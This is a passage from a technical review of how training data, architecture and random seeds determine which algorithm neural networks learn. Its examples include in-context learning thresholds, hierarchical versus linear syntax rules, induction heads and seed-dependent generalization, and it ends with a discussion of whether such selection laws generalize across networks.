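Singh and colleagues found the opposite. In their image task, networks with larger embeddings reached higher in-context accuracy and lost it more slowly. Extra width consistently helped networks trained on sequences that required memorizing, but not those trained on sequences that required copying. They conclude that the two circuits compete for space and that width reduces the competition. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. In the image task, copying was enough to answer every training sequence correctly, so abandoning it would have improved a wide network's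 performance little. In the Markov task, retrieval always predicts the training chains better than inference does.

Depth had no consistent effect on fading in the image task, and an 18-layer network reached a lower peak than a 12-layer one.

### Long training above the threshold

Raventós and colleagues reported that above the task diversity threshold, longer training keeps bringing a network closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues say this claim has been refuted. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, networks still behaved mostly like ridge after 100,000 steps, but during training they had moved closer to both ridge and dMMSE, and had approached dMMSE faster.

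The two groups measured different things. Raventós and colleagues tracked the distance to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues used a relative distance,

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

where h is the network and d is the difference between two sets of predictions. With mean squared error as d, which they used for regression, this is exactly the network's position along the line from ridge (0) to dMMSE (1). A network that starts far from this line can approach both ends of it while drifting toward dMMSE. The drift is real, but it does not contradict the observation that the network was also getting closer to ridge.

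According to the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, every network eventually switches to memorizing if dMMSE has any advantage in training loss, although this can take extremely long. This is an extrapolation, because they did not observe a switch in the runs with 256 and 512 regression tasks. Their regression runs also had at most 4,096 tasks, while the main threshold that Raventós and colleagues found was above 16,000.

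In the Markov task, the evidence from 2026 favors a limit above which generalization lasts. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* measured the time from the start of inference from pairs until the training loss fell below what inference can achieve. For K chains, this time grew approximately as

$$\frac{1}{(K_2^*-K)^2}$$

with $K_2^*$ at about 7,000. By this formula, going from 3,500 to 5,250 chains makes the wait four times as long, and at 7,000 it becomes infinite. No experiment can observe an infinite wait, so the limit depends on the fitted curve, though it is fairly close to the earlier estimate of about 5,000 from partial memorization.

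The likely cause is limited capacity. In a simplified version of the retrieval circuit, the capacity limit grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to about the number of entries in a chain's matrix. Removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the vector into predictions lowered the limit tenfold. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no such limit, because its compression estimate penalizes storing a large table of tasks but never rules it out. Nguyen and Reddy found no capacity limit in their task because their networks could memorize far more items than the threshold required. Whether long training brings back memorization may therefore depend on the size of the network relative to its set of tasks.

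## Data composition in language tasks: grammatical rules or surface patterns

Two rules can both fit every sentence in a training set but give different results on new sentences. A network trained on such a set may learn the language's actual rule, which depends on how words group into phrases, or a surface pattern based only on word order. The mix of sentences in the training data strongly affects which one it learns, even when every sentence fits both.

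### The question-formation test

In the standard test, a network must turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. English forms these questions by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. For the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

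In training, the network forms questions only from statements such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", where the first auxiliary is also the main one. *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018) applied this test to recurrent networks, and later studies mostly use the dataset from *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020). Half of its 100,000 training examples are questions, and the other half are statements for the network to copy. Statements like the one about the singing unicorn occur only among the copying examples, so the network is never trained to turn them into questions.

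Researchers then ask the model for those questions and score the first word. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that chooses randomly among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" scores 25%. A companion test uses verb endings. When the model changes "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" to the present tense, the hierarchical rule gives "smiles", while a linear rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun gives "smile".

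### Training length, depth and objective

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers overwhelmingly followed the linear rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues found that such studies had stopped training too early. Murty's team trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, using ten seeds per depth. At the best depth, the average score on the question test was below 40% when accuracy on ordinary questions stopped improving, which is when earlier studies had stopped training. By the end of training, it was between 80% and 90%.

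They call this structural grokking because the network moves from one rule to another, rather than from memorized answers to a rule as in ordinary grokking. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that test accuracy in their runs on the same data fell to 0%, as expected under the linear rule, before some runs moved to the hierarchical rule.

Generalization also depended on depth. Most seeds generalized at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. The best depth was where a tree-shaped computation could most closely approximate the network's own, whereas the weight norm did not identify that depth.

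Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, give a different reason for the earlier failures. They compared five training objectives on five tasks, and only language modeling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. In language modeling, the loss includes every word of both the statement and the question. Networks trained this way averaged about 76% on English questions over five seeds. When the loss included only the words of the question, networks scored at most 60% at any depth from 2 to 16 layers. These networks also trained for 300,000 steps, so long training is not enough with an unsuitable objective.

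### The sentences that tip the choice

Qin and colleagues changed the copying examples but not the questions. In a center-embedded sentence, a clause separates the subject from its verb, as "who doesn't sing" does above. In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "the dogs that do wait". None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the copying examples included no center-embedded sentences, but most did when all the copying examples were center-embedded. All the networks scored 100% on ordinary questions.

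The copying examples contain no questions, so they can't show which auxiliary to move. Qin and colleagues attribute the examples' influence to what the network needs in order to predict the next word. In right-branching sentences, the verb directly follows its subject, so the network can choose the verb's form from pairs of neighboring words. In center-embedded sentences, a clause of any length may separate the two, so tracking phrases is more efficient. The network then apparently uses the same phrase structure to form questions.

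Small changes in the mix had large effects:

| Right-branching share of the copied sentences | Result on the question test |
|---|---|
| 0% | Mostly the hierarchical rule |
| 1% | The hierarchical rule much less often |
| 10% | Stable runs split between the two rules |
| 99% | The linear rule in all runs |
| 100% | Neither rule, about 25% correct |

The last row probably reflects unfamiliarity, because these networks had never seen a clause between a subject and its verb.

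Many runs with mixed data never settled. To measure this, Qin and colleagues computed the average change in test accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

A run that swings between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint has a value of 0.6, and a steady run has one near 0. The stable runs all ended at about 100% or 0%. Runs were unstable more often when the data contained a substantial mix of sentence types than when one type dominated. For mixed data, then, the composition determines the probability of each rule but not the outcome of a single run.

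The boundary also depends on the task. In the verb-ending test, the model learned the hierarchical rule with most seeds when trained on a half-and-half mix, but a mix with only 1% right-branching sentences was enough to disrupt question formation.

### How many kinds of sentence

The number of sentence structures in the training data determines whether a network learns any general rule. Qin and colleagues held the number of center-embedded sentences in the training set at 50,000 and varied the number of distinct syntax trees among them. With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable but the networks memorized structures. A network that had copied sentences with a single structure applied the hierarchical rule to that structure and similar ones, and guessed on the rest. With 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. When 99% of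 the copied sentences were right-branching, greater diversity led to the linear rule instead.

Diversity and the share of center-embedded sentences could be the axes of a phase diagram. Qin and colleagues sketch one, but their experiments cover only a few lines across it.

Ahuja and colleagues propose an explanation for the role of diversity that resembles the tradeoff between loss and complexity in in-context learning. They wrote grammars for each rule and scored each grammar by adding a logarithmic term for its simplicity to one for its fit to the training data. They did this for a verb-agreement task with 120 sentence types and for a version with only 12.

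| Grammar | Simplicity (120 types) | Fit (120 types) | Total (120 types) | Total (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of memorized sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any kind of word after any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the hierarchical grammar fits slightly worse than the linear one but is much simpler, so it has the highest combined score. With 12 types, the grammar without any real structure scores highest. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences in each case followed the hierarchical rule with 120 types and showed no preference with 12. This agreement with the scores is encouraging, but it rests on two datasets, and the calculation doesn't explain why networks start with the linear rule.

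### From test scores to algorithms

A test score on inputs where the two rules disagree can rule out one of them, but it cannot show that the network uses the other, because several algorithms could produce the same answers.

Some networks follow neither the hierarchical rule nor the linear one. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) tested models trained on speech to children, and looked separately at which auxiliary a model puts at the front and which it deletes. The most common preference was to copy the first auxiliary to the front and delete the main one, as in "Doesn't my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Scoring only the first word would count this as the linear rule, although finding the main auxiliary requires some grasp of structure. Only about a quarter of the preferences were fully hierarchical.

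A network can also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer that scored 30% partway through training and switched off some of its attention heads, without changing any weights. One resulting subnetwork scored 100%, while another scored 0% but still answered ordinary questions perfectly. They could find both kinds of subnetwork until the end of training, even as the full network moved closer to the hierarchical rule. The same search failed on untrained networks, so pruning alone does not create the rules.

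When they added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork. This links the training data to the network's internal structure as well as its answers. But in networks with one attention head per layer, they usually found neither a linear nor a hierarchical subnetwork. These networks still scored about 70%, and it is unknown what they compute.

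The training data may also change which algorithm a network learns without changing its score. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers to predict the last word of sentences from an artificial grammar. In one training set every sentence had the same tree shape, and in the other the shapes varied. Transformers trained on either set reached practically the same loss on test sentences with the fixed shape.

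Parley then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from each layer. After training on the fixed shape, each layer took the prediction one level higher in the grammar. After training on varied shapes, the first half of the network identified the phrases, and the second half used them to refine the prediction. This resembles the inside-outside algorithm, a standard method for ambiguous sentences that finds possible phrases and then checks them against their context. The comparison is flawed because the fixed-shape network had three layers and the others had six or twelve. Three-layer networks never reached the best loss on varied shapes, so a matched comparison would need deeper networks for both. How varied the data must be to change the computation is also unknown.

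### Evidence from larger language models

Researchers can use induction heads, which also appeared in the Markov chain experiments, to study algorithm selection in language models trained on more realistic text. The heads' attention on a repeated random sequence serves as an order parameter.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, used it to map 60 models with 50 million parameters each. They generated text from the word-pair statistics of real English and varied two properties of its repetitions. Frequency is how often a word A returns after an earlier A that was followed by B, and reliability is how often B then follows again. The fitted boundary for induction heads was

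$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

For the heads to form, B has to follow about 37% of the time if such returns make up 10% of the text, and about 89% of the time if they make up 1%. These two frequencies are the axes of a phase diagram that shows whether the heads form inside the network.

For natural text, Aoyama and colleagues also predict when the heads form, in number of training tokens:

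$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

B is the number of sequences per update, and C is their length. The formula matched models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

The amount of repetition in natural text affects how strong the heads become. When Aoyama and colleagues selected passages so that fewer contained repeated word pairs, the heads were weaker but did not form significantly later. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, the heads did not form.

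Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples contribute most to induction heads. Many were repetitive code and markup. They then retrained models of 14 to 160 million parameters with these samples removed or duplicated, changing at most 10% of the samples. Removal delayed the heads and duplication made them form sooner, but their final strength was similar. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that a first round of language training made perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 45% lower after 10 million words of further training but only 1% lower after 300 million. One induction circuit accounted for most of this early advantage. Ordinary text is evidently enough for a model to form induction heads without such help.

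Data can also have a lasting effect on which strategy a model learns. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can pick the name it has seen more often, pick by position in the question, or compare the actual areas. They trained 163-million-parameter models on natural text plus a small share of example comparisons. When that share was 0.01% or less, the models moved from using frequency to using position and stayed there. At 0.1%, they went on to compare areas correctly, and at 1% they skipped the position stage. Making all countries about equally common in the text weakened the frequency stage.

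The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of openly documented language models. The models with 13 and 32 billion parameters compared correctly, while those with 1 and 7 billion still relied on position. However, Chan and colleagues inferred these strategies by checking which features predicted the models' answers, so the internal mechanism is unknown. They also did not vary the large models' training data.

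*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) did vary the data at a larger scale. It reports sharp thresholds in the share of fact-rich text needed to learn facts, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but it measures accuracy alone. The most detailed measurements therefore come from the smallest models:

| Training condition | Largest models, in parameters | What researchers measured |
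|---|---|---|
| Frequency and reliability of repetitions | 50 million | Attention of induction heads |
| Selected training samples | 160 million | Attention of induction heads |
| Share of example comparisons, frequency of names | 163 million | Strategy inferred from answers |
| Batch size and sequence length | 350 million, plus existing models of up to 7 billion | Attention of induction heads |
| Share of fact-rich text | 6.9 billion | Accuracy |
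| Model size and training length | 32 billion, existing models only | Strategy inferred from answers |

Weight decay and initialization scale, the axes of many small-model phase diagrams, are missing from this list.

One obstacle is cost. Chen and colleagues traced influential samples in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining those models was too expensive. A harder problem is finding an order parameter that means the same thing in different models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models with about a billion parameters can rely on different kinds of attention heads for the same task. In one model, removing the heads that seemed specialized for continuing a sequence lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing heads that attend to the previous word lowered it by 57.6. A single model may also use more than one mechanism for a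 task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of circuits found on different versions of the same task. In just 43 of the 136 pairs, each circuit also explained the model's behavior on the other version.

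## What the random seed decides

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different networks. In some experiments, the seed changes only details of the learned algorithm, such as which frequencies it uses. In others, it changes the algorithm itself or the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

### Predicting frequencies from the initial weights

In modular addition, networks with trainable embeddings end up with a few frequencies, and different seeds give different ones. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tried to predict them from the initial weights. With modulus 59, a random embedding contains all 29 frequencies in roughly equal amounts, but training keeps only three to five. The initial strength of frequency k is

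$$\lVert F_k\rVert^2,\qquad F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{p-1} e^{-2\pi i kn/p}\,E_n$$

where $E_n$ is the embedding of the number n. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other initial weights and the training data. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. They then enlarged or shrank a single frequency in the initial embedding. When it was much stronger than the rest, it survived in nearly every run, and when it was much weaker, it rarely did. Initial strength is therefore a cause of survival.

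Predictions for individual frequencies are less reliable. Some strong frequencies died out, and some that started near zero survived. A linear classifier that used each frequency's strength and growth at step 4 separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. That accuracy means little unless the classifier's data contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors, because if four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will survive is right 86% of the time.

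The training data may account for some of the remaining uncertainty. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives the dominant frequencies from training-data statistics that enter the gradient, and a random training split changes those statistics slightly from run to run.

### How a small lead grows

He and colleagues explain the selection one neuron at a time. Their theory covers one-hot networks with a squaring activation, trained on the whole addition table from very small weights. Each neuron starts as a random mixture of all frequencies. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of its wave in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. The misalignment D is twice the phase of the input wave minus the phase of the output wave. While the weights are small,

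$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}\approx -p\Big(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D$$

A well-aligned frequency grows fastest, and one more than 90° out of alignment shrinks at first. Under the third equation, D normally moves toward zero, and does so faster when the waves are larger.

Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned and α = √2·β for both, which is the ratio that growth tends toward. Then β grows at the rate 2pβ², so 1/β falls at the same constant speed for both frequencies. If β starts at 1.1 for one and 1.0 for the other, in some very small unit, the first reaches 110 when the second reaches only 10, so a 10% lead has become a factor of 11. With exponential growth, the lead would have stayed at 10%.

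He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the best-aligned one comes to dominate. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, for a class of commutative groups, the largest frequency dominates if all of them start perfectly aligned.

Neither result covers ordinary random weights, which vary in both size and alignment. But in this approximation the frequencies within a neuron do not affect one another. Someone who knows the initial weights could therefore predict the seed's effect by solving the equations for each frequency separately and seeing which one starts growing rapidly first. The effect is harder to predict in networks like those of Ding and colleagues, where frequencies interact through shared embeddings and the training data are incomplete.

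### Random details within a regular class

Symmetry limits how much training conditions can determine which frequencies a network learns. For a prime modulus, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant turns one frequency into another but leaves the addition task unchanged. So if the distributions of initial weights and training splits are symmetric across numbers, every frequency is equally likely, whatever the width or weight decay. A selection law can still predict how many frequencies a network learns and which ones tend to occur together.

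In a wide network, even the set of frequencies may not depend on the seed. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that each neuron is equally likely to end up with any frequency, for commutative groups in which only the trivial irrep is its own conjugate. With modulus 23 there are 11 frequencies. If M neurons reach theirs independently, as they do in the small-weight approximation, the probability that a given frequency is missing is

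$$\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{M}$$

If each neuron independently gets one of 11 frequencies, all equally likely, the chance that no neuron has a given frequency is 39% for 10 neurons, 6% for 30 and 0.007% for 100. In He and colleagues' network of 512 neurons, the seed therefore mainly affected which neuron had which frequency and phase. Networks with trainable embeddings keep fewer frequencies, so the seed also affects which ones they keep. Ding and colleagues found that more frequencies survived when the embedding had more dimensions.

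### Different algorithms near a boundary

The seed can also determine which of several circuits a network learns. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied transformers trained on tasks such as finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copying what followed it. They proved that if a network's weights start in a certain low-dimensional set, gradient descent keeps them there, so a few coordinates can describe all of training. In a simplified case where several circuits could solve the task, the starting point determined which one the network learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions that led to different circuits. Ordinary random weights start outside the set, and the evidence that training moves toward it is only experimental.

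Such regions show how a deterministic process can produce a probabilistic law. For training conditions c, the probability of learning algorithm A is

$$P(A\mid c)=\int_{B_A(c)}\rho_c(w)\,dw$$

where $\rho_c$ is the distribution of the initial weights and $B_A(c)$ is the set of initial weights from which training leads to A. (If the order of the examples also varies, the formula needs an average over orders.) When nearly all initial weights lie in one region, the seed hardly matters. When a change in training conditions moves the edge of a region through the bulk of the initial weights, the seeds split between algorithms.

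Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) observed such a split on the question-formation test in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using 80 seeds per setting. Some of the training sentences favored one rule over the other. When 10% of those sentences favored the hierarchical rule, some networks scored 0%, as the linear rule would, and others scored 80% to 100%. Raising this share made networks more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but some still learned the linear rule when the share was 100%.

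Deeper networks followed a single rule more consistently, but which rule they followed still varied between seeds. With 90% hierarchical sentences, most three-layer networks scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and a few scored 0%.

### The same test score, different behavior

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, that ordinary test scores can hide such differences. They further trained BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small final classifier and the order of the examples.

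On ordinary test sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best network got a third of them wrong, so a favorable seed did not produce a reliable grasp of syntax. The variation was limited to one of the test's six main categories.

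*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) suggests that the more successful of these networks used syntactic features, while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the two groups lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

Smaller differences between seeds may be due to the particular test questions used. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a sentence-pair task. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of test questions was only 0.21. Real differences between networks therefore accounted for about 7% of the variance. For the larger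 model, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so real differences accounted for about 86%. A spread from 0% to 66% is far too large to be due to the choice of test questions, but a gap of half a percentage point between two seeds may well be.

### Smooth probabilities and sudden jumps

If seeds fall into two groups, a gradual change in probability can look like a sudden gain in ability. Suppose successful networks score 90% on some task and failed ones score 10%, and four increasingly large networks succeed with these probabilities:

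| Network size | Probability of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 34% | 10% |
| Second | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| Third | 55% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 70% | 66% | 90% |

As networks get larger, the average score across seeds rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 10% to 90%. An experimenter who trains only one network of each size could see the score jump at any increase in size, or even fall. Using the same seed number for every network does not prevent this, because the same seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes.

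Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks at each size. As width or depth increased, the share of networks scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. No network succeeded with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer, but a separate group of successful networks appeared as soon as that minimum size was reached. Many networks of that size still failed, so the most common score jumped only at a larger size.

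Zhao and colleagues also scored the networks with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single digit or symbol of the answer, and the networks still formed clusters. The two groups are therefore not an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong, which answers part of the criticism that abrupt gains come from discontinuous metrics.

The evidence from larger language models is less direct because training them from scratch many times is expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead reset the last attention layer and the output layer of existing Qwen2.5 models, then continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 different resets per mixture. With 5% questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0%. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With more than 20% questions, every copy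 scored at about the guessing level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored at or above the guessing level with 10% questions.

The low-scoring group had failed to learn the answer format, so the split mostly reflects whether a model gives a valid answer, not whether it can identify the right one. All copies also shared most of their initial weights, so models trained independently from scratch might vary more.

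### Levine's problem

In *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026), Levine posed an open problem about networks that learn group multiplication. For a fixed finite group, a network with one hidden layer starts from Gaussian random weights and trains by gradient descent in infinitely small steps, with weight decay. The irreps visible in the trained network's outputs form a random subset of the group's irreps. The problem is to find a probabilistic selection law that gives the probability of each subset as a function of width and weight decay.

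Predicting how often each set of irreducible representations (irreps) is learned across random seeds takes more than a ranking of irreps. S₅ has six nontrivial irreps, which form 64 possible subsets. If each irrep were present independently of the others, six probabilities would determine the probability of every subset. But irreps may compete for neurons or make one another unnecessary, in which case the prediction must also account for how they occur together.

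The result that neurons are equally likely to acquire any frequency partly answers Levine's question for some commutative groups. It assumes training on the full table without weight decay, and it describes single neurons, while Levine asks about the whole network's output. The same paper leaves open the distribution for groups with larger irreps. Weight decay makes the problem harder because it can remove frequencies that a few neurons had already acquired.

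Levine poses a similar problem about behavior on new inputs. In a simplified video game, a coin usually lies at the right end of the level, so "move right" and "go to the coin" both fit most of the training data. Levine asks how likely a network is to move right when the coin is elsewhere. The probability may depend on the network's width, the input encoding, and the share of training games with a randomly placed coin. For linear networks, the encoding determines the answer, regardless of the seed. For nonlinear networks of finite width, the problem is open even with two hidden neurons.

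When there are only two outcomes, a probabilistic law could take a simple form:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}=a+bx$$

Here x is a training condition, such as the logarithm of the weight decay. The two algorithms are equally likely at x = −a/b, and b measures how quickly the probabilities change around that point. Estimating b at several system sizes would help distinguish a phase transition from a crossover.

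### How many runs a test needs

A single run can't confirm or refute a predicted probability of 60%. If the true probability is P, the share of n independent runs that learn algorithm A has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

The table covers 5, 20 and 100 runs. The third column gives the exact 95% confidence interval for P when 60% of the runs learn A. The last column gives the largest probability, at 95% confidence, that some other algorithm could still have when every run learns A.

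| Runs | Standard error if P = 50% | Interval if 60% of runs learn A | Upper limit for another algorithm if all runs learn A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 15% to 95% | 45% |
| 20 | 11 points | 36% to 81% | 14% |
| 100 | 5 points | 50% to 70% | 3% |

The last column applies to several earlier results. Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in all five of their networks, but five runs can't rule out another algorithm occurring almost half the time. In all 20 ordinary runs by Jeong and colleagues on S₅, the network learned the same four-dimensional irrep, but a different outcome could still have a probability of up to 14%. Many grokking experiments use three seeds per setting, which is enough to detect a large change in timing but not to estimate a probability.

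Comparing two training conditions takes more runs when the expected difference is small. An experimenter needs about a dozen runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 20% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, but nearly 400 for a change from 50% to 60%. Fitting one formula across many conditions makes better use of the same runs. With 20 runs at each of ten values of x, an experimenter can estimate a and b from all 200 runs, even though the estimate at any single value remains rough.

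## Whether selection laws are what generalizes across networks

The learned algorithm varies with training conditions and sometimes with the seed, so reverse-engineering one network is a poor guide to what another has learned. The rule that connects conditions to algorithms may be more stable across networks. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that interpretability research should map the range of algorithms that networks learn, as well as explain single solutions.

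### The proposal and its rivals

Let P(A | c) be the probability that training under conditions c leads to algorithm A. Such a probability always exists, since anyone can train many networks under c and count the outcomes. The proposal is only interesting if a short formula gives these probabilities:

$$P(A\mid c)=f(c;\,u)$$

Here, u is a small set of constants that describe the setup, such as the architecture and the kind of task. In the strong version of the proposal, f and u are both the same across a broad class of networks, so researchers can predict what a new network will learn without training it. In the weak version, only f is the same, and researchers have to measure u for each kind of network. If each kind of network needs its own f, the proposal is false.

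One rival view is that all the networks share a more abstract algorithm, as McCracken and colleagues argue for modular addition. A shared algorithm is useful when it is specific enough to predict something, such as how many frequencies a network needs. It is less useful when networks follow contradictory rules, because any description that fits both the linear and the hierarchical rule for forming questions, for example, must leave out how they differ.

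Another view is that the input-output function stays the same across networks. Networks trained on enough of the addition table all add correctly, however they compute the sum. But networks may agree only on inputs that resemble their training data. McCoy and colleagues found this in the 100 versions of BERT they trained.

The most skeptical view is that there are only local results, each true of one architecture, task and training method. To refute it, a proposed law has to predict results that have not yet been observed.

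*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a broad case for general laws. It points out that researchers know the architecture, data, objective and update rule, and can record every weight at every step. Training is hard to analyze because these parts interact in complicated ways, but researchers have found special cases they can solve exactly and simple formulas for quantities such as test loss.

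This argument supports selection laws only indirectly. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to describe mainly coarse averages and to break down in many small or handcrafted settings. Most selection laws come from such settings, and which algorithm a network learns is a finer detail than its average loss.

They compare their program to physics and the study of networks' internal mechanisms to biology. Philosophers have long debated whether biology has laws. Their standard example is Mendel's law of segregation, according to which half of an organism's egg or sperm cells carry one copy of a gene and half carry the other. The law has exceptions, and it holds only because evolution took a particular course. Selection laws are in a similar position, so the criteria from this debate are useful here.

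### What philosophers ask of a generalization

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, argues that a generalization can explain something only if it is invariant, meaning that it holds under at least some interventions on its variables. An intervention on X changes X in a way that can affect Y only through X. For example, a spring's force is proportional to its extension (Hooke's law) until someone stretches it too far. The law still explains the force within that range, though a law with a wider range would give a deeper explanation. We can test a selection law by changing one training condition and checking whether the learned algorithm changes as predicted. But passing this test does not show that the law holds for other networks. In Woodward's view, Mendel's law can explain a population that obeys it even if other populations do not.

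Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, puts more weight on whether knowledge from one experiment can be used elsewhere. Every law depends on conditions that could have been different, as Galileo's law of free fall depends on the mass of the Earth. In Mitchell's account, laws differ in how stable these conditions are across space and time, and a law with exceptions is still useful if people know roughly where it applies. We can test a selection law by listing the conditions it depends on and checking how common they are among trained networks. Woodward objects that a regularity can be stable without explaining anything. The cosmic background radiation has the same temperature everywhere, but changing it in one region would not change it in another, so the regularity does not explain the temperature in any region. The link between weight norm and generalization could be similar.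 It is widespread, but the student network that Singh and colleagues trained generalized while its norm rose.

In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* (1999), Cartwright argues that regular behavior comes from stable arrangements of parts, shielded from outside interference, which she calls nomological machines. Mars follows Kepler's ellipse only if no other large body disturbs it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers looked for such a body and found Neptune. The capacities of the parts, such as the capacity of masses to attract each other, carry over to new arrangements, as does the rule for combining them. Generalizing to new networks therefore requires knowing what each training condition tends to do and how these tendencies combine. Researchers know some of the tendencies, for example that attention can multiply and that weight decay penalizes circuits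 that need large weights. They know less about how the tendencies combine. In Kataria's sweep, the effect of weight decay on the time to generalize depended on the amount of data.

Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, discusses patterns that recur in physically different systems. Each fluid has a critical temperature, above which liquid and vapor are no longer distinct. It is 647 K for water and 304 K for carbon dioxide. Just below it, the difference in density between liquid and vapor follows

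$$\Psi \propto \varepsilon^{\beta}$$

where ε is the relative distance from the critical temperature. The exponent β is about 0.35 for both fluids, so moving from 1% to 2% below the critical temperature increases the difference by about 27% in each. When the physicist Guggenheim divided temperatures and densities by their critical values, the data for eight fluids fell on one curve. The matching test for selection laws is whether results from different networks also fall on one curve after rescaling. Researchers would also need to know which networks belong together. In physics, the number of dimensions and the symmetry determine the class, and a two-dimensional magnet has an exponent of 1/8. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, argues that such shared properties explain universality, which Batterman denies.

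### Four candidate laws

The table compares four candidates.

| Candidate | Variables | Range tested | Success on unseen settings | Constants refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-width boundary between pizza and clock | Attention rate, width | Rates from 0 to 1, widths from 32 to 512, one modulus, one weight decay | One pizza network at width 1,024, found after several tries | Slope and position of the line |
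| Weight-decay boundary between memorizing and grokking | Learning rate, weight decay | 84 learning rates and 90 decay strengths, modulus 23, one seed | Timing rule also held in 1,890 transformers, but the boundary itself was not predicted in advance | Four, fitted to the same boundary |
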